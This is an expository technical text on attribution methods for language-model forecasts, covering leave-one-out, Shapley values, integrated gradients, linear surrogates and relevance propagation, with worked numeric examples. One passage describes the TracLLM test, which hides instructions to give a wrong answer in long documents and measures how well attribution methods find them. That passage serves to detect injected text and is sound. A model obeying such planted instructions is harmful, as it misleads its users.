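# Attribution methods for explaining the forecasts of text-based language models, and their limits for non-additive models

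## What does it mean to attribute a forecast to the text it was made from?

Language models now forecast interest rates, share prices and world events from news articles and other text. An attribution method gives each piece of the input text a score for its contribution to one such forecast. An analyst might conclude from these scores that a report of job cuts lowered a model's employment forecast by 1.2 and a story about a new factory raised it by 0.4. Analysts then add such scores, average them over months and turn them into percentages. This treats the forecast as a sum of separate contributions from each piece of text, but many forecasts do not have that form.

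A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating. There are several ways to get a forecast from the model, and what an attribution method has to explain depends on which one is used.

### Three kinds of forecaster

In the simplest kind of forecast, the model outputs a single token. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, gave Wall Street Journal articles one at a time to Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google. The prompt contains the article, a question about whether the news will increase or decrease a named quantity, and an instruction to output only P for an increase, U for uncertain or N for a decrease. One article, from August 2019, reports that the bank BNY Mellon has lost a fund-servicing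 client to a rival, and mentions near the end that the bank is also cutting about 200 jobs. When the question is about employment, the forecast is the set of probabilities the model assigns to P, U and N as the next token. The researchers read these probabilities directly from the model, so the forecast has no sampling noise.

Models that forecast world events work with longer texts. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on prompts containing a question, background, rules for settling the question and passages from retrieved news. The model reasons in writing, then gives a short answer and the probability that it is right. One test question was which country in the Americas would report the most cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, by mid-July 2025. The first retrieved article is a warning to American travellers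 about dengue, a different disease. The second and third are 2023 pieces about a chikungunya vaccine, one of which mentions over 30,000 suspected cases in Puerto Rico after the virus arrived in 2014. A user would reasonably want to know whether any of these articles affected the answer. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many systems pass all the evidence to the model together, and that a reader of the resulting rationale cannot isolate the effect of any single item.

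A third kind of forecaster continues a series of numbers with the help of accompanying text. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 71 such tasks and uses a prompt that contains a passage of context, the history as pairs of times and values, and the future times for which the model must return values. In one task, the history is a city's electricity consumption, and the text describes a heatwave of about three hours in which consumption reached roughly five times its usual level. In another, a cash machine has been under maintenance for seven days at a time, at regular intervals. The text says to assume no maintenance in future, but a method that used only the numbers would repeat the gaps.

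In some systems of this third kind, a separate language model turns the text into a vector (a list of numbers), and a forecasting network combines the vector with the series. These systems never put the text and the series into one prompt.

### Which output the scores explain

For the one-token forecaster, the usual choice is the forecast log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two outcomes' probabilities. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues use log(p(P)/p(N)), which is positive when the model gives an increase a higher probability than a decrease, and negative when the reverse is true. Just before producing probabilities, the network computes an unbounded number called a logit for each possible token, and the log odds of two tokens are the difference between their logits.

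The same change in log odds can change a probability by different amounts, depending on the starting point. With two possible outcomes, a rise of 2 in log odds from −1 to +1 takes the probability from 27% to 73%, while a rise from +2 to +4 takes it from 88% to 98%. An article with a log-odds score of 2 has therefore moved the forecast by 46 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second, but a table of log-odds scores would show the two articles as equal. Readers need to know which scale a score uses to interpret it, because either scale can be appropriate. A bettor cares about percentage points, while someone studying the network may prefer log odds, the quantity closest to its arithmetic.

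When a model has three permitted answers, P, N and U, attribution scores for the log odds of P against N explain which of those two it favours, but not how much probability it gives them together. Suppose a model gives P 60%, N 30% and U 10% after one article, and P 6%, N 3% and U 91% after another. The log odds of P against N are about 0.7 in both cases, although the second forecast is almost wholly undecided.

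The stated probability of a reasoning forecaster is different because the model writes it out as text. It can vary between runs on the same prompt, so *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) averaged it over three runs when studying the effect of removing articles. It also need not match the chance of being right. In the same paper's test of an 8-billion-parameter forecaster, answers with a stated probability of 93% were correct 70% of the time. Finally, the stated probability applies only to the answer the model gave. If removing an article switches the answer from Brazil to Bolivia but leaves the stated probability at 0.4, the forecast has changed even though the number is the same. An attribution for this kind of forecaster therefore has to fix an answer and explain the probability of that answer.

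When a forecast is a series of numbers, we have to choose which number to explain. An hourly forecast for the next 24 hours has 24 outputs. The heatwave sentence should matter greatly for three of them and little for the rest, so a score for the daily average would understate its effect on those three, and a score for a single hour overnight might miss it.

### What can receive a score

An attribution method can score individual tokens in the input to show which words mattered, or whole articles to show which source mattered. It can also score quantities inside the model, which requires knowing a little about the model's structure.

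The models here are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. The network keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which each layer updates in turn. Information moves between positions through attention. At each position, an attention unit computes a weight for every token it can use and takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens. The weights sum to one, so extra text in the prompt takes weight away from the text already there. This is a first reason to doubt that the effects of two articles add.

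Single coordinates of the residual stream rarely mean anything to people, because the network spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a separate, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert the residual stream vector into a much longer list of numbers. Most of these numbers are zero, and the autoencoder can rebuild the original vector from them. Each coordinate of the list is called a feature and often matches a concept that people can name, such as inflation or hedging. The autoencoder that Chen, Didisheim and colleagues used has 131,072 features. They linked 7,278 of these to economic topics by generating sample texts on each topic and recording which features responded.

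In the BNY Mellon article, the features that stood out depended on the question. Features for passive investing and equity markets stood out when the question was about the S&P 500 share index, and features for human resources did when it was about employment, consistent with the 200 job cuts. These are activations, and a feature can be active without affecting the answer, so an attribution score must also account for the feature's effect on the output. Interpreting the score also depends on the feature's label. If a feature labelled "human resources" in fact responds to any mention of a company's staff, the label may be misleading even if the score is accurate.

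### Baselines, sums and interactions

Every attribution score compares the actual input with another input, called the baseline. For text models, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) suggests replacing each token's vector with a vector of zeros. For a forecaster that reads news, a prompt with no articles is a natural alternative. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes a baseline as an uninformative input to which the model gives a score near zero. Forecasters seldom give such a score, because their training influences the forecast even when the prompt contains no articles. A model may, for example, put the chance of a rate rise at 27% before it reads any news. The attribution scores then explain the difference between 27% and the final forecast, but not the 27% itself.

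A comparison of forecasts with and without text can overstate the text's contribution if removing the text also removes other inputs. Reported results for Aurora, MM-TSFlib and TaTS, three systems that combine text with number series, showed better forecasts with the text input switched on than off. In *Semantics or Structure?*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced the text with an empty string, a fixed phrase, text from other dates or text on another subject, and left everything else unchanged. The mean squared error changed by less than 0.5% in all three systems. Switching the text off had raised the error by 7.5% in TaTS and 1.9% in MM-TSFlib because the switch also removed a column of numbers computed from the past of the series. By default, that column makes up half of the TaTS forecast. In MM-TSFlib, setting the column to zero while keeping the text raised the error by 1.5%,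 most of the apparent gain from text. Aurora never uses the column, and switching off its text did not change its average error.

This finding comes from one benchmark, whose texts differ little from one date to the next, and from systems whose text encoders stay fixed during training. Prompted models can rely heavily on text. Williams and colleagues tested a large Llama model on tasks they had written to require the context. Its error score was 0.159 with the context and 0.473 without it.

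Once there is a baseline, one can ask that the scores account for the whole change. Completeness is the property that they sum to the output minus the baseline output. It sounds like a guarantee of correctness, and for one class of models it nearly is. An additive model is one whose output is a constant plus one separate term for each input:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w₁(t₁) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

Here b is the constant and each w depends only on its own input. When no such sum fits the output, the remainder is interaction, the part that depends jointly on two or more inputs.

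Take an invented example. The question is whether a central bank will raise interest rates. In article A the bank's governor promises a rise if inflation passes 3%. Article B reports inflation of 3.4%. Two forecasters produce these log odds, with the probabilities in brackets:

| Articles in the prompt | Additive forecaster | Forecaster with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | −1 (27%) | −1 (27%) |
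| A only | 0 (50%) | −1 (27%) |
| B only | +1 (73%) | −0.5 (38%) |
| A and B | +2 (88%) | +2 (88%) |

Both forecasters start at −1 and finish at +2, so complete scores must sum to 3 for each. For the additive forecaster, article A adds 1 and article B adds 2 whether or not the other is present, so their scores are 1 and 2. For the second forecaster, the governor's promise (A) adds nothing alone, and the inflation figure (B) adds 0.5 alone. The remaining 2.5 appears only when both are present, because the promise is conditional and matters only once its condition holds. Scores of 0 for A and 3 for B are complete, and so are 1.25 and 1.75, which split the interaction evenly. Completeness gives no reason to prefer either pair, and a reader could not tell from either that most of the change requires both articles.

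Additivity also depends on the scale. The forecaster in the table is additive in log odds but not in probabilities. A alone adds 23 percentage points and B alone adds 46, but together they add 61 rather than 69. A real model can be non-additive in log odds too. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) used a transformer trained on film reviews to score two pieces of text, first separately and then joined together. The log odds for the joined text did not equal the sum of the log odds for the separate pieces. A simple word-weighting model on the same task gave the sum, as it must by design.

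### Explaining the model and explaining the world

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, if developers train a second program to explain a model's outputs in the style of human explanations, what it writes will tend to be plausible, but nothing in the program's construction ties it to the model's computation. The paper describes a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case when legal consequences depend on it, because readers have no sign that they should distrust it.

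The same doubt applies to a forecaster's written reasoning. A model may cite one article when its probability depends on another, and article-removal tests by Sarfati and colleagues support this. Attribution scores are open to the same doubt, because a high score for "inflation" in a forecast of interest rates would look right to an economist even if the method had produced it by accident.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, distinguish explanations of how the model behaves from explanations of how the variables in the data are related. For example, if headlines about petrol prices usually accompany high inflation figures, and a forecaster uses only the figures, a method true to the model gives the headlines no credit. A method true to the data may give them some, because they carry information about the figures. The researchers argue that the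 right choice depends on the application, and different choices did better in their two cases, credit risk and biological discovery. That seems correct, since a refused borrower needs to know what the lender's model used, while a biologist has little interest in the model for its own sake. Auditing a forecaster also requires an explanation that is true to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, a method that can only be true to the data because it estimates scores from data and predictions without any access to the model.

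Even a description that is true to the data does not establish causation, and an attribution can be true to the model when the forecast itself is wrong. Of the fourteen quantities that Chen, Didisheim and colleagues had their model forecast, it did worst on the three-month Treasury bill rate. Over 2000–2021, its forecasts of that rate had a correlation of −0.40 with those of professional forecasters. During the 2008 crisis, the model forecast a rise where the professionals expected a fall. Its justification was a flight to safety, in which frightened investors buy government debt, and it left out the central bank's rate cuts. A rush to buy Treasury bills would in any case push their rate down. If the model's computation rested on crisis news of that kind, a faithful attribution would correctly give that news high scores, even though the forecast was bad.

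Such an account can still help find the fault. The researchers raised the activation of the feature most strongly associated with quantitative easing, the large-scale buying of bonds by central banks, and the model then forecast a decline and cited the central bank's response. This is good evidence that the forecast is sensitive to the feature, but weaker evidence that the feature's absence caused the original mistake, since a strong enough intervention on another feature might also have changed the forecast.

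## How is a score for one input computed?

Two methods can give the same article very different scores for the same forecast, even when both work exactly as intended. A small invented forecaster shows how. It gives the log odds that a central bank will raise interest rates, and it can read up to four articles. Articles A and B report the same statement by the bank's governor, so the second adds nothing to the first. Articles C and D matter only together, because C contains a conditional promise and D the news that the condition holds. Let a, b, c and d equal 1 when the article is in the prompt and 0 when it is absent. The log odds are then

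F = −1 + 1.2(a + b − ab) + 0.8cd

With no articles, F is −1, a probability of 27%. With A, B or both, F is 0.2 (55%). C or D alone leaves F at −1, but together they raise it to −0.2 (45%). With all four articles, F is +1 (73%). The change to explain is therefore 2, of which 1.2 comes from the governor's statement and 0.8 from the combination of C and D. The formula does not determine how to divide the 1.2 between A and B, or the 0.8 between C and D, and the methods divide them differently.

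### Taking articles out and putting them in

The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when one input is removed and all others stay:

LOOᵢ = F(all inputs) − F(all inputs except i)

Removing A leaves the term 1.2(a + b − ab) at 1.2 because B is still present, so F stays at 1 and A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. Removing C reduces the product cd to 0 and F from 1 to 0.2, so C scores 0.8, as does D. The four scores sum to 1.6 instead of 2, so leave-one-out is not complete. The scores suit an analyst who wants to know whether the forecast would hold without one of the sources. They measure credit poorly, since A and B together account for more than half of the change but both score 0.

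The opposite procedure starts from an empty prompt and adds a single article:

Aloneᵢ = F(input i only) − F(no inputs)

A and B now score 1.2 each, and C and D score 0, so the scores sum to 2.4. These scores measure the effect each article would have if it were the only evidence.

Both procedures run the model n + 1 times for n inputs, once for the reference prompt and once for each input. They need only the probability that the model assigns to a fixed answer, not access to the model's internals. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trace the removal of single tokens, which they call erasure, to Li and colleagues (2017). Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, remove sentences and paragraphs from a prompt and record the drop in the log-probability of the model's original response.

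There are several ways to remove part of an input. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replace a token's vector with zeros. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) delete the tokens from the prompt and mention placeholder text as an alternative. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that how to define absence is often the most consequential choice in methods of this family. For whole articles, deletion seems the natural choice, because a prompt with three articles is as ordinary as one with four.

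Scoring is also harder when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a forecast. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method can score a single statement in a response, given the context, the question and the response so far. If that statement is the final probability, the response so far includes the model's reasoning, which may already contain the key figure from article D. Deleting D then changes little, because the model can still read the figure in its own reasoning. To measure D's effect on the whole forecast, an analyst has to make the model reason again without D several times, because the reasoning varies from one generation to the next. Each run counted below then becomes several full generations.

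### Averaging over orders

The scores for A depend on whether B is already in the prompt. Shapley values, which go back to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on games with many players, deal with this by averaging. Imagine adding the articles one at a time in every possible order, and recording how much F rises when article i arrives. The average rise is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S and i) − F(S) ]

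The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. In half of the 24 orders, A comes before B and adds 1.2. In the other half it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.6, and B's is the same. C adds 0.8 when D is already present, which is also half of the orders, so C and D get 0.4 each. The four values add up to 2.

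Shapley values are always complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the model's output on the full prompt and its output on the empty one. Adding the inputs one at a time, in any order, produces changes in output that sum to this difference, and averaging over orders preserves the sum.

Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset of the n inputs, which is 2ⁿ runs, or 16 for four articles and over a million for twenty. The usual remedy is to draw a few orders at random, which takes about n runs per order. These estimates are also complete, even with a single order, so completeness is a poor guide to their accuracy. For example, the order A, C, B, D gives scores of 1.2, 0, 0 and 0.8, which sum to 2 even though each is far from its Shapley value. In a random order, A's contribution is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0, so the standard error of its estimate is 0.6 divided by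 the square root of the number of orders, or about 0.27 after five orders and 0.13 after twenty.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave Shapley values much of their present standing. It considers all explanations that consist of a constant plus one score for each input present, and shows that only Shapley values meet three requirements. The constant and the scores must sum to the model's output, absent inputs must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs.

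The theorem identifies one additive explanation, but it gives no reason to think that an additive explanation suits the model. For example, the Shapley values of 0.6 for A and 0.6 for B are the same as those for two unrelated articles that contribute 0.6 each.

The result also does not specify what F(S) means. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists several versions. In Baseline Shapley, an absent input takes its baseline value, which corresponds to the deletions used here. Lundberg and Lee instead define F(S) as the expected output given the inputs in S. The scores then reflect relationships between inputs in the data, not just how the model uses each input, so an article that has no effect on the model's output can still receive credit.

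### Using gradients

Every score so far requires running the model on altered prompts. With access to the model's weights there is a cheaper way. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives when a network is trained, gives the sensitivity of one output to every input in a single backward pass. Gradient times input multiplies each sensitivity by the size of the input:

GIᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

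When the input is a token, xᵢ is a vector and the product is a dot product. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh credit the method to papers from 2014 and 2016. They apply it to the difference between the model's outputs for two candidate tokens. When those outputs are logits, this difference is the forecast log odds between the two tokens.

To apply the formula to the example, let a, b, c and d take any value between 0 and 1. The derivative with respect to a is 1.2(1 − b), which is 0 when b is 1. The derivative with respect to c is 0.8d, which is 0.8 when d is 1. At the full input, the scores are 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.8, the same as the leave-one-out scores. They agree because F is linear in each variable when the other three are fixed, so the slope equals the change in F when that variable goes from 0 to 1.

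Gradient times input can fail because real networks are nonlinear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit, although setting x to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Something similar can happen when a forecasting model's input contains plenty of evidence for one outcome, since small changes to any one article may no longer change the forecast.

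The same paper's remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a straight path from the baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + t(x − x′) dt

In the example, the path starts at zero, and all four variables equal t at each point along it. The derivative for a is 1.2(1 − t), which averages 0.6 between t = 0 and t = 1. The derivative for c is 0.8t, which averages 0.4. Integrated gradients are complete because F's rate of change along the path is the sum of a separate term for each input, and integrating that rate over the path gives the total change in F.

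These are the Shapley values again, which follows from a theorem by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, described in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Suppose each of the other articles is in the prompt with probability t, independently of the rest. Owen showed that the expected effect of adding article i, averaged over all t from 0 to 1, is its Shapley value. For A the expected effect is 1.2(1 − t), and for C it is 0.8t, which are the derivatives above. At t = 0 the formulas give the scores for each article alone (1.2 and 0), and at t = 1 they give the leave-one-out scores (0 and 0.8). So these three methods differ only in which values of t they use.

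Whether integrated gradients match Shapley values depends on the form of F. In a language model, scaling a token's vector to half its length differs from including the token half of the time. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives an example where the two methods disagree. The output is the smaller of two inputs, which have baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. On the straight path, the first input is always the smaller, so integrated gradients give it the entire change of 1. Shapley values give each input a half, because the output stays at 0 unless both inputs take their actual values. The paper calls the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

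It also objects that Shapley values require running the model on mixtures of input and baseline unlike anything in its training. For text, this is true when single words are scored, because a sentence with half of its words missing is strange. It is not true when whole articles are scored, because a prompt with two articles out of four is normal. Such a prompt is also more normal than the inputs used by integrated gradients, such as one in which every token's vector has half its usual length.

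The integral has to be approximated in steps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports needing 20 to 300 gradient calls, while Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used five steps. In the example, five steps with the gradient taken at the end of each give all four articles a score of 0.48, which hides the difference between the two pairs. Fifty steps give 0.59 for one pair and 0.41 for the other. Completeness is a useful check here, because the five-step scores sum to 1.92 instead of 2, a sign that the steps are too coarse. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh could not have used this check on their final scores, because they rescaled the scores for each candidate token to a common length before subtracting one set from the other, so the results need not sum to the change in log odds.

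### Fitting a simple model to random removals

A third approach is to remove many random combinations of inputs and fit a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced this as LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting an interpretable model in its neighbourhood. For articles, the fit looks for a constant w₀ and weights w₁, …, wₙ that minimise

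Σ π(z) × [ F(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ) ]² + penalty

Each z is a list of ones and zeros showing which articles were in the prompt on one run, and π(z) is the importance given to that run. The penalty discourages complicated explanations. The fitted weights are the attribution scores. The model being explained can be a black box, as long as it returns a probability.

If we run the four-article forecaster on all 16 subsets, count each subset equally and leave out the penalty, the fitted weights are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, with a constant of −0.9. Each weight is an article's average effect when every other article has an even chance of being present, which is Owen's formula at t = ½. The weights sum to 2 here only because the articles interact in pairs. If three articles instead contributed 0.8 together and nothing otherwise, this fit would give them 0.2 each, a total of 0.6, while their Shapley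 values would be 0.27 each, so linear surrogates are not complete in general.

KernelSHAP, one of the methods in Lundberg and Lee's paper, makes them complete by choosing π(z) differently. For n inputs, a run with k of them present gets the weight

π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of n. With four articles this is 0.25 for runs with one or three articles and 0.125 for runs with two. For the empty and the full prompt it is infinite, which forces the fitted line through both outputs and so guarantees completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and no penalty the fit returns the Shapley values, and that LIME's own weights, chosen by rule of thumb, do not. The guarantee of exact Shapley values requires all subsets. In practice an analyst samples some of them, and the scores are estimates.

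ContextCite is a version for language models. It includes or excludes each source with equal probability, records the log odds of the original response on every run, and fits a linear model with LASSO, a form of regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. This suits prompts where most sentences are irrelevant to the answer. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have taken 99 runs. Two sentences were responsible for nearly all of the effect, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

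*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same method for single tokens and also needs fewer removals than there are sources. The penalty shrinks every weight towards zero, including those that stay above it or below it, so LASSO scores tend to understate effects slightly. If the penalty setting of 0.01 used in that paper were applied directly to the ones and zeros of the example, it would take 0.04 off each article's score, and the scores would sum to 1.84.

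### Relevance propagation and attention weights

Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the model's output backward through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. Bach and colleagues devised it in 2015 for image pixels. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) explains its guiding idea, which is that the total stays constant from one layer to the next. The method needs the model's weights and a single backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to a trained forecaster by multiplying the input by a modified gradient, and Sarpong and Commey note that one common variant equals plain gradient times input in simple networks without constant terms. The method is harder to apply to transformers because they multiply quantities computed from the text. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025)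 describes a variant, AttnLRP, that splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. Its rule for the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, does not preserve the total, so completeness fails there.

The scores also depend on how the network computes its output. If the example's forecaster computes F term by term as written, the equal split gives A a score of 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. But the same function can be written as 0.2 − 1.2(1 − a)(1 − b) + 0.8cd. With all four articles present, the product (1 − a)(1 − b) is zero, so the method passes no score back through it, and A and B score 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* makes the general objection that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different attributions under this method. The objection is strongest for someone who cares only about inputs and outputs, while a researcher who wants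 to know what happens inside the network may welcome the difference.

Attention weights are not attributions, even though the model already computes them and they sum to one. A weight shows how much of a token's vector goes into an average, but not how the rest of the network uses that average, if at all. Weights are never negative, so an article that lowers the forecast looks the same as one that raises it. After the first layer, the vector at a token's position already contains information from earlier tokens, so attention to a word in article D may reflect the contents of article C.

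Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, adding up the attention that each source receives over all layers and attention units. This performed almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Attention weights can still be useful when combined with gradients, which measure the effect on the output that the weights alone do not capture. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this combination gave faithful attributions for models of hospital records, about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

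### What the scores cost for long prompts

The table gives the example's scores with the cost and access that each method requires. The articles in each pair have the same score.

| Method | A, B | C, D | Sum | Always complete? | Cost for n inputs | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each article alone | 1.2 | 0 | 2.4 | No | n + 1 runs | Probabilities |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | No | n + 1 runs | Probabilities |
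| Shapley values | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | Yes | 2ⁿ runs, or about n per sampled order | Probabilities |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | No | As many runs as the analyst chooses | Probabilities |
| KernelSHAP | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | Yes | 2ⁿ runs, or a sample of them | Probabilities |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | No | One forward and one backward pass | Weights |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | Yes, with enough steps | 20 to 300 gradient calls | Weights |

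Attribution methods also disagree on real models. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Differences in computing time between methods hardly matter for one forecast but become decisive for an archive. Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining 137,778 predictions of patient mortality would take about 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 with LIME. Language models need far more computation than the small models in that study, which read numerical records.

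Scoring quantities inside the model can also take a lot of computation. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares its own method, which needs one backward pass for any number of internal components, with activation patching, which alters one component at a time and reruns the model. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with about 14,000 components to score, patching takes about 14,000 runs, each over the full prompt. Gradient times input is attractive for sparse autoencoder features mainly because it avoids running the model once per feature, and there may be many thousands of features to score.

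The compute needed for leave-one-out grows at least with the square of the prompt's length. Doubling the length while keeping passages the same size doubles the number of passages to remove, which doubles the number of runs. Each run also processes twice as much text.

Liu and colleagues reduce the computation in several ways. A transformer's computations for a token depend only on the text before it, so everything ahead of the removed passage can be reused. This saves about half of the work in theory and gave a speed-up of 1.6 in practice. They also score whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only within the promising ones. This assumes that the scores of the sentences in a paragraph roughly add up to the effect of removing the paragraph, which would not hold if sentences were duplicated. Finally, they use a small model in place of the large one. On questions that require combining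 several Wikipedia paragraphs, leave-one-out scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88. Combining such measures made attribution over 300 times faster in some settings. It is less clear whether small models would do as well for forecasts. They can find the sentence that contains an answer, but may find it harder to weigh conflicting evidence as a larger model does.

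*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the K passages most responsible for an output, where K is small. It divides the context into at most 2K groups of passages and scores each group with a method such as sampled Shapley values. It keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats the process until every group is a single passage. The number of model runs grows with the logarithm of the number of passages.

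In their main test, they hid an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in a long document and checked whether each method could find it. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B on stories averaging 18,409 words, split into 100-word passages. Each method returned five passages, and precision is the share of those that contained planted text.

| Method | Seconds per output | Precision |
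|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 5 | 0.95 |
| Leave-one-out | 464 | 0.21 |
| Linear surrogate, 500 removals | 648 | 0.78 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 1,043 | 0.71 |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 4,280 | 0.93 |
| TracLLM | 645 | 0.96 |

Scoring each passage alone did almost as well as the best method because every planted instruction was sufficient by itself, like articles A and B. Leave-one-out did so badly because four copies remained whenever it removed one. Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to test two planted texts that worked only in combination, like C and D. Scoring each passage alone found 14% of these planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%. TracLLM's speed advantage over plain Shapley values grows with context length. In a single trial with a context of 40,000 words, Shapley sampling with 20 orders took 18 times as long as TracLLM.

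TracLLM's scores are good for finding passages, but they are not shares of a forecast. Wang and colleagues average only the largest 20% of a passage's contributions across the sampled orders, because they consider the other orders uninformative. In the four-article example, with enough sampled orders, A and B would score 1.2 each and C and D would score 0.8 each. These scores sum to 4, twice the change being explained.

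The support for all of these shortcuts comes from experience with particular models and tasks. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) offers a shortcut with a proof. It gives each input a variable that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), implemented by gradually masking attention to that input. A leave-one-out score is the effect of raising one variable from 0 to 1. The gradient with every variable at 0 gives the first-order part of that effect for all inputs at once. For the higher-order parts, the algorithm takes further derivatives of the gradient along random directions and averages over several directions to separate the contributions of different inputs. It computes the scores exactly for the few inputs with the largest expected errors.

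To estimate all leave-one-out scores to within an error proportional to ε, the algorithm needs on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε model evaluations. Halving the permitted error therefore slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. This number does not depend on the length of the prompt, although each evaluation still has to process the whole prompt and takes more computation than an ordinary run. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm limited to the same kind of queries can do fundamentally better.

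The guarantee holds only if the model is stable, meaning that the higher-order parts shrink fast enough. Stability depends partly on how one builds the dials. There is little evidence so far that language models are stable. Liaw and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B on one prompt with 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer to a factual question. After they set that passage aside and scored it exactly, the higher-order parts shrank over the four orders they measured. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that with 12 passages it may be quicker to remove each one in turn.

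## How are scores added up into articles, topics and months?

Scoring every token in a newspaper archive produces millions of numbers, and scoring thousands of features at every token produces far more. Analysts therefore total or average the scores for articles, topics and months. The same scores can give different answers depending on how analysts combine them. Chen and colleagues' pipeline for explaining the forecasts of Gemma-2-9B-IT includes most of the usual steps.

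### From one token to one month

The model read Wall Street Journal articles from 2000 to 2021. It read each article fourteen times, once for each quantity to forecast, such as employment, housing starts, consumer prices or the S&P 500. Only the name of the quantity changed between readings. Each reading gives one output to explain, the forecast log odds of an increase against a decrease, written ℓₐ for article a.

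The pipeline attributes ℓₐ to sparse autoencoder features in layer 20 of the model. Let zⱼₐₛ be the activation of feature j at token s of article a, and let gⱼₐₛ be the derivative of ℓₐ with respect to that activation. Three formulas turn these quantities into a topic score:

cⱼₐ = Σₛ zⱼₐₛ × gⱼₐₛ

cⱼₜ = average of cⱼₐ over the articles of month t

Cₖₜ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ × cⱼₜ

The first formula multiplies the gradient by the activation (gradient times input, with the activation as the input) and sums over the article's tokens. The second averages a feature's scores over a month, and the third combines the features of topic k using weights that sum to one.

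Suppose an inflation feature is active at three tokens of an article, with activations of 5, 2 and 4 and gradients of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.05. Multiplying each activation by its gradient and adding the results gives the feature's score for the article, 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.9. If the feature scores −0.3 on the month's only other article, its monthly score is the average of the two, 0.3. If the topic has one other feature, with a monthly score of −0.1, and the two features have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the topic's score for the month is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × (−0.1) = 0.2.

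To summarise the whole period, Chen and colleagues take the absolute value of each monthly topic score, add these values within each of five broad themes, such as corporate finance, and average the totals over the months. They report the results as percentages.

### How features get their topics

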